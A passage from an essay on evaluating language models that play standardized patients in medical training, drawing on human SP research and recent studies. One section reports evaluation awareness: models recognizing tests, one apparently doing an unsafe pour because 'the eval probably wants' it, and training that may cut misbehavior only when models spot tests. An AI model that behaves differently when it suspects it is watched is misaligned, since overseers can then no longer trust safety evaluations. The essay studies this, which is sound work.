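Some of this variation may come from how researchers count detections. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online consultations in China, put the detection rate at zero because no doctor had voiced any suspicion, so it would have missed a doctor who was suspicious but kept quiet. Many studies don't report detection at all. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients (USPs)* (2025), which covers 128 articles, found no information about detection for 48 studies.

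Residents in the study by Kahan and colleagues scored substantially higher on visits where they detected the standardized patient. This held across visits by the same resident, so it doesn't only reflect better residents being better at spotting actors. Kahan and colleagues conclude that the residents could do more than they usually did. But asking more questions could also have helped residents detect the actor, by giving them more chances to notice that something was off.

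*Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared 111 experienced internists with 59 final-year students. The same actors played the same cases, but the students knew they were seeing standardized patients and the internists didn't. The internists did worse at following up on clues and planning care. Their odds of planning care well were 0.43 times the students' odds. For example, if 70 percent of students had written an appropriate plan, about 50 percent of internists would have done so.

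Schwartz and colleagues attribute the gap between the internists and the students to the unannounced visits, because they assume experienced doctors are more competent than students. But the internists were also working in real clinics, perhaps with other patients waiting, while the students were in a test center. The comparison shows that exam results can be a poor guide to ordinary practice, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the students knowing they were being tested.

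Observation may affect standardized patients (SPs) too. They fill in checklists more accurately if trainers give them feedback at random than if they get none, and constant feedback isn't clearly better than random feedback. The improvement may come from the feedback itself rather than from feeling watched. To find out how SPs score when no trainer seems to be checking, a program can send in an examinee they don't recognize.

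### When models recognize a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the activations of six models. Given one prompt from an evaluation and one from ordinary use, it picked out the evaluation more than 70 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models represent the difference internally, but not that it affects what they do.

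Some models say they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a report that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The paper also notes that OpenAI's training against scheming reduced covert misbehavior in tests but made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing the tests.

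*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, has more direct evidence about behavior. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. Two other open models differed in the same direction. However, the researchers didn't randomize when a model became suspicious, and a task with an obvious danger may be easier both to recognize as a test and to refuse.

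A model that suspects it is being tested isn't always more careful. In one *SayDo* task, a model wrote that it was in a simulation and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured.

Other results suggest that recognizing a test often makes little difference. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' saying they are being tested has little effect on their behavior. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed as much drift as the rest. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, just as a doctor can suspect that a patient is an actor and keep quiet. In *SayDo*, the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely to support firm conclusions about them.

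*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of awareness that can distort a safety test in opposite directions. A model may misbehave more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake, and the test then overestimates the problem. If it realizes that the test is about its own behavior, it may be more careful, which leads the test to underestimate the problem.

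These studies concern safety, and their results may not carry over to role-playing. When a model plays a patient, a simulated setting matters less because students' practice interviews are simulated too. The test questions' resemblance to those real students ask matters more. A sudden question about the world's longest river is easy to recognize as a test. The model might then stay in role more carefully, or it might treat the question as a quiz and answer as a helpful assistant.

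A developer can measure this more cleanly than Schwartz and colleagues could with doctors. The developer makes copies of the same conversation and, in a random half of them, tells the model that the next messages are a test of its role. Any consistent difference between the two halves is an effect of the announcement. This doesn't show what happens when a model becomes suspicious on its own, so the developer should also compare the model's responses to polished test questions with its responses to similar questions from real students, with the typos and unfinished sentences left in.

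Suppose the chest-pain patient mentions his father unasked in 3 percent of conversations with the polished questions and in 9 percent with the students' questions. The model may have recognized the polished questions as a test, or it may handle messy ones less well. Either way, 9 percent is the better estimate of how often students will encounter the problem.

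## Realism as well as consistency

Suppose the chest-pain patient answers correctly in a hundred conversations and never mentions his father unless asked. If he also calls his pain "retrosternal" and thanks students for their thorough questions, they aren't learning to talk to a frightened man. Educators who train SPs have always needed both realism and consistency. *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation* quotes Barrows's distinction between simulated patients, who learn to be realistic, and standardized patients, who learn to play the case the same way for every student. Exams need more consistency, while teaching needs more realism.

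### Fixed facts, free wording

A student might say to the SP, "This must be frightening for you." If the SP has to answer everyone with the same sentence in the same tone, a kind student learns no more from the patient than a brusque one. The exam is fair, but it doesn't test how a student's manner affects the patient. If each SP instead reacts in whatever way feels natural, one student may get a patient who opens up at once, while another who says the same thing gets a patient who stays silent.

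*Improving the assessment of communication competencies in a national licensing OSCE* (Monti, Klöckner-Cronauer and colleagues, 2020) describes a symposium where 29 experts discussed this problem for the Swiss licensing exam. Every candidate has to be able to get the same medical information, however well they communicate. Some experts therefore wanted to keep the information the same but let the patient's manner depend on the candidate's. They suggested giving SPs examples of how to react to unsatisfactory, intermediate and good responses.

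In the chest-pain case, the patient could keep giving short answers if the student ignores his fear. If the student just tells him not to worry, he could say "All right" without looking any calmer. If the student explains what will happen next, he could relax and talk more freely. The facts and disclosure rules are the same in all three versions. Trainers can rehearse these reactions, and raters can check them. The experts also warned that students who come to expect an emotional cue at every station may start producing rehearsed sympathy. Nobody had yet tested the symposium's suggestions in an exam.

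Three trainers in Basel, Pleines Dantas Seixas, Speier and Künzler, take a similar approach in *The case space model within the OSCE framework* (2021). They let SPs move freely within the limits of the script and use acting exercises to show them where those limits are. The trainers stopped asking for authenticity because clinicians recognized several quite different types of patient as authentic, which confused SPs who thought they were playing the one authentic version. They now ask for believability, so different people can play the same symptoms in their own way if everyone accepts that a patient could be like that.

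Performances can all be believable and still differ in ways that matter. In the Alberta exam, all four SPs playing the teenager could have been believable, although only two conveyed any worry about the mother. The case writer has to decide whether that worry is a fact of the case or a matter of style. SPs' freedom to choose their own words also needs limits. "Like a weight on my chest" and "a tight feeling" both describe pressure, but "like a knife", which sounds just as natural, would lead a student toward different diseases.

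### Correct facts from an unconvincing patient

Models are often good at repeating the facts of a case. The following replies from the chest-pain patient contain no false facts, yet each would make him a worse patient:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Volunteering the whole history | When the student asks what brought him in, he lists the pain, the arm, the cigarettes and his father's death |
| Speaking like a clinician | "The pain radiates to my left arm" |
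| Agreeing too readily | The student says it is probably stress, and he accepts this with relief |
| Staying articulate | He describes frightening pain in long, well-ordered sentences |

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little variety in behavior as the most common problems with model-played patients. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (2025), Cook, Overgaard and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic counted such faults in 60 written conversations about a chronic cough or diabetes. Physicians on the research team played the clinician in 48 of them, acting as either an average student or resident or a poor student. In the other 12, a model played both clinician and patient. Three physicians then rated every conversation without knowing which version of the patient they were reading.

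They gave the conversations an average of 4.7 out of 6 for overall authenticity. Across their 180 ratings, they marked the patient as wordy or oddly phrased in 52 percent, overly agreeable in 31 percent and too easily convinced by the clinician in 19 percent. They noted too much volunteered information in 16 percent. The patient switched to playing the doctor in only 3 percent. (The abstract calls these percentages of conversations, but each conversation counts three times.)

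In 18 percent of the ratings, a physician noted that the patient wasn't offended or confused by a clinician's poor performance. This figure probably understates the problem, because only 48 of the 180 ratings concerned conversations with the deliberately poor student. Students won't find out that a question was badly worded if the patient understands it anyway.

Agreeableness can also make part of the role hard to recognize. One version of the patient was supposed to want fewer tests and treatments. With the better of the two models, GPT-4.0-Turbo, physicians recognized this wish in 42 percent of their ratings and saw no preference in most of the rest. They recognized another patient's money worries in 98 percent. The models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the listed faults are still worth looking for.

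The physicians' ratings weren't very reproducible. The intraclass correlation for a single rating of overall authenticity was 0.34. Cook and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model, which could play the same case differently the second time. But their analysis can't separate such differences from each physician's own inconsistency. Separating them would require physicians to rate the same transcripts twice.

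In *Feasibility of Large Language Model–Based Standardized Virtual Patients to Support Clinical Decision-Making*, BaHammam (2026) rated the same transcripts twice, two weeks apart. The transcripts came from 41 dental students in Riyadh, who worked in eight groups and interviewed two patients played by GPT-4o. Agreement between the two rounds was only moderate (weighted kappa 0.42), so at least some of the noise in such ratings comes from the rater.

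The median rating was 4.5 out of 6 for overall authenticity but only 3 for coherence. One reason is that the patients knew too much. In almost all 16 conversations, they accepted dental jargon. When a group asked about "parafunctional habits," the patient denied having any, then explained on request that the term referred to grinding or clenching the teeth. When another group asked about unusual tooth morphology, the patient said there was none, although a dentist would have to look to establish that.

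Other replies revealed that the patient was working from a prompt. When asked where they lived, one patient answered, "I haven't mentioned my place of residence." The students were working in a second language and often typed only two or three words, but the patients never asked for clarification. When a question was vague, the patients tended to answer with everything that might be relevant.

BaHammam suspects that training models to be helpful is partly responsible. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare models with different training. The students were very satisfied with the session, but their satisfaction is a poor check on realism because they were in their second year and may not have known how little a patient usually understands.

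An LLM judge may also miss these problems. When Cook and colleagues had GPT-4.0-Turbo rate the same 60 conversations, it gave the patients an average of 5.6 out of 6 for being humanlike, a point more than the physicians did. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between prompts could end up with a patient whose speech resembles the judge's output.

### Depressed patients who sound too ill and talk too much

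Psychiatric cases are harder because the manner of speaking is often part of the illness. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment*, Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a synthetic voice and had it play four people with depression. Each patient's prompt included a target score from 0 to 6 for each of ten symptoms, such as sadness and poor sleep. Five experienced clinicians interviewed all four patients and scored them without knowing the targets.

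The clinicians agreed well with each other (the intraclass correlation for the total score was 0.90). But the patients ranged from mildly to severely depressed, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, from 0.68 to 0.99, because there were only four patients.

The clinicians also scored the patients as more ill than intended, by an average of 5.8 points out of 60, enough to move someone into a different severity category. (The paper gives the average difference per symptom as 0.52, but its figures for the four patients average 0.58, which also fits the total.) The model may have exaggerated the symptoms, or the clinicians may have been inclined to score high. The researchers didn't check the clinicians' scoring beforehand, so they can't tell which.

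After 19 of the 20 interviews, the clinicians agreed that the patient had stayed a coherent character. In the other interview, the clinician found the facts consistent but the behavior at times inconsistent, which a checklist of facts would have missed. One clinician also criticized a patient for talking far too much for someone severely depressed.

In all 20 interviews, the clinicians agreed that the patient's behavior matched the intended symptoms. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they had just seen the target scores next to their own, which Bossio Botero and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced them. It would be better to ask about realism before revealing the targets.

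### Steering a model toward memory loss

A model prompted to play someone with a failing memory still has to write the lapses on purpose, and they may come out too neat. In *Beyond Prompt*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed the model's activations instead. Their system, StsPatient, simulates problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning or social cognition.

To find the direction for memory loss, the researchers had a language model write pairs of instructions and replies, one from an impaired patient and one from a healthy person. They averaged the difference in activations between the two, much as Lu and colleagues did to find the Assistant Axis. While the patient is speaking, the software adds this direction at random points:

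new activations = old activations + gate × strength × direction

The user sets a severity, which is the probability that the gate is 1 rather than 0 for each token (a word or part of a word). The software changes about one token in five at a severity of 0.2 and about four in five at 0.8, while the strength stays the same. Earlier methods varied the strength, which tended to have little effect at low settings and produce gibberish at high ones.

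To test the system, evaluators read ten-turn conversations and chose, from six options, up to two impairments they thought the patient had. When GPT-5 played the therapist, human evaluators' choices included the intended impairment in 84 percent of StsPatient's conversations, compared with 68 percent for the best patients that relied on prompts. Choosing two options at random would include the intended impairment a third of the time. StsPatient ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while those prompted patients ran on GPT-5.

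The improvement in realism was much smaller. Human evaluators rated StsPatient's authenticity at 3.96 out of 5 and the best prompted patient's at 3.83. When people played the therapist, the scores were 3.94 and 3.91. So the method mainly makes the intended impairment easier to recognize rather than making the patient more lifelike.

The human evaluators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 for the type of impairment, 0.71 for authenticity and 0.75 for usefulness in training. Agreement between people and the LLM judge on the type of impairment was lower, at 0.67. However, the evaluators and the human "therapists" were volunteers from the researchers' group and their academic colleagues, who had all studied the same background material on cognitive impairment. They may share a textbook idea of memory loss that a nurse on a dementia ward would find unconvincing.

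The researchers used no recordings of real patients to find the direction, so it reflects a language model's version of impairment. When they added the direction for social cognition and asked the model what a meaningless symbol represented, it swore and refused to answer. Some people with such an impairment are disinhibited, but a patient who swears at every student would be a caricature. Conversations with real patients would be a more convincing standard, and clinicians could compare the simulated ones with them.

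The random lapses in StsPatient raise the problem of fairness again, because one student may meet a patient who remembers his father's heart attack and another a patient who doesn't. That variation is realistic and fine for practice, but in an exam the blueprint would have to specify what the patient has forgotten and leave only the hesitations to chance.

### A rating form for simulated mental-health patients

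Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, developed a form that covers most of these faults. A rater scores the patient from 1 to 5 on eight qualities:

- fidelity to the case
- a coherent illness over time
- a coherent person with a life around the illness
- patient-like language
- realistic emotion and behavior
- a believable pace of disclosure, with plausible uncertainty and insight
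- natural responses to the interviewer
- cultural and social plausibility

A ninth score covers overall authenticity. The rater also ticks a box if the patient contradicted the case, added important clinical facts, overshared or had too much insight, sounded like a clinician or an assistant, or was a cultural stereotype.

Two psychology experts used the form on 30 psychiatric cases, each in two versions played by GPT-5.6 Terra. In one version, the model got the raw case and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it got a structured profile with a personality, a life story and a disclosure rule for each fact. Each expert interviewed one version of every case, in Persian, without knowing which version it was.

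| Result in 30 interviews | Raw case | Structured profile |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault ticked | 16 | 4 |
| Excessive disclosure | 11 | 3 |
| Artificial expression | 12 | 2 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 | 1 |
| Expert's first diagnosis was the intended one | 24 | 29 |

The patients given the raw case rarely invented clinical facts, but about a third revealed too much and more than a third sounded artificial. Someone who checked only for invented facts would have passed 28 of the 30. The structured profile greatly reduced both faults, although we can't tell from the study which part of the profile was responsible.

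The comparison has some limits. Only 78 of the 120 cases in this group produced a profile that passed the researchers' automatic checks, and the 30 came from those, so results for an arbitrary case might be worse. The better diagnoses are also ambiguous evidence of realism, because Mohammadi and colleagues wrote the profiles with the diagnostic criteria at hand, which they acknowledge can introduce clues, and because real patients aren't always easy to diagnose. Each interview had only one rater, so there are no figures for agreement between raters, and the researchers haven't validated the form statistically.

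The form's average score can conceal a serious fault. A patient who gets 5 on seven of the qualities and 1 on disclosure averages 4.5, the same as the mean for the structured profiles. The form's instructions therefore call for reporting the ticked faults separately.

Scales for human SPs ask for rather different things. Oom, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the performance of simulated patients*, validated a short scale in Lisbon, and *Standardized patients in psychiatry* describes a questionnaire from Vienna:

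| What the rater judges | Mental-health form | Lisbon scale | Vienna questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be a real patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps to the facts of the case | Yes | No | No |
| Discloses at a believable pace | Yes | No | No |
| Speaks like a patient, not a clinician | Yes | No | No |
| Stays in role | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overacts | Only as part of emotional realism | No | Yes |
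| Appearance fits the role | No | Yes | Yes |
| Challenges the student | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the student good feedback | No | Yes | Yes |

The SP scales have no separate item for clinical language, probably because most SPs don't know enough medicine for it to be a common problem. They also don't cover factual accuracy, which is checked with other tools, such as the accuracy lists used at Manitoba. A developer could borrow the question about challenging the student, since models tend to be too agreeable. The Vienna questionnaire also has an item on whether the SP adjusted the role to the student's level. Such adjustment is useful in teaching but would be a fault in an exam.

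One rating isn't enough to assess an SP or a language model. Wind, van Dalen and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing simulated patients in an educational setting*, estimated that a reliable assessment of one SP takes 12 completed checklists. Very high scores also make it hard to tell a good SP from an excellent one. In Lisbon, the average score for role-play was 4.71 out of 5.

### The performer behind the role

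An SP brings more to a case than the script contains. In *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* (2025), SPs describe trying to "be the person, not just the symptoms," and point out that real patients can be inarticulate or reluctant. *Pre-roling* (2026) lists questions that help an SP find this person, such as how the patient talks, how he makes small talk and jokes, and what he fears. Answering the same questions can fill gaps in a model's blueprint. An SP can fill the remaining gaps from personal experience, while a model has to draw on what it has learned from other people's writing.

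The work also strains SPs, partly because they have to remember a lot and get the medical details right. They can tell the trainer, ask for a break or turn down the role. If a model playing a patient writes that it is exhausted, this may just be part of the portrayal. If the developer asks it outside the role, it answers as an assistant character, and training has shaped how that character talks about itself. Both answers are much weaker evidence of strain than an SP's complaint. A role-play score also can't show whether a model could experience strain at all, which is a separate question.

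Researchers differ on whether the assistant character is comparable to the actor behind a part. Shanahan and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the assistant is itself a role with no authentic voice underneath. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and leave open how much agency that author has. At one extreme, the model is a neutral machine for running characters, and the assistant is the closest thing in it to a person. At the other, the model has aims of its own, and the assistant is only a mask.

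Someone evaluating a model-played patient doesn't have to settle this. An actor's habits can show through a part, and so can the assistant's. When faculty members tried out an early version of BaHammam's patients, some of the patients asked how they could help. Lu and colleagues' model-played lawyers still called themselves an AI. The assistant character resembles a performer in this limited sense, but these observations don't show that it has a life outside the role, as an actor does.

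A school that only wants to know whether one patient is good enough for its students can assess the role from transcripts alone. A developer who wants to know why a patient fails, or how the next one will turn out, also needs to look at the model. For example, the same model might play the chest-pain patient, a sullen teenager and a talkative widow. If only the chest-pain patient is too agreeable, his blueprint probably needs work. If the teenager is just as agreeable, the fault is probably in the model, and the developer may need to fine-tune it, add a checker or choose another model.

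How a model plays a role is also poor evidence of how it behaves outside that role. Convincingly playing a suicidal patient, or playing a gentle patient, doesn't show whether the model is safe for a user in distress. To learn that, the developer has to test the assistant character directly.

The developer should also test whether the model can leave the role when it has to. If a student says during the interview, "I need to stop, I'm having chest pain myself," an SP would drop the part and get help. A model playing the patient should also stop and tell the student to call for help, but this would count as a failure on a consistency score. The blueprint should specify when the performer must step out of the role, and the developer can test this by adding the student's message to a copy of the conversation.
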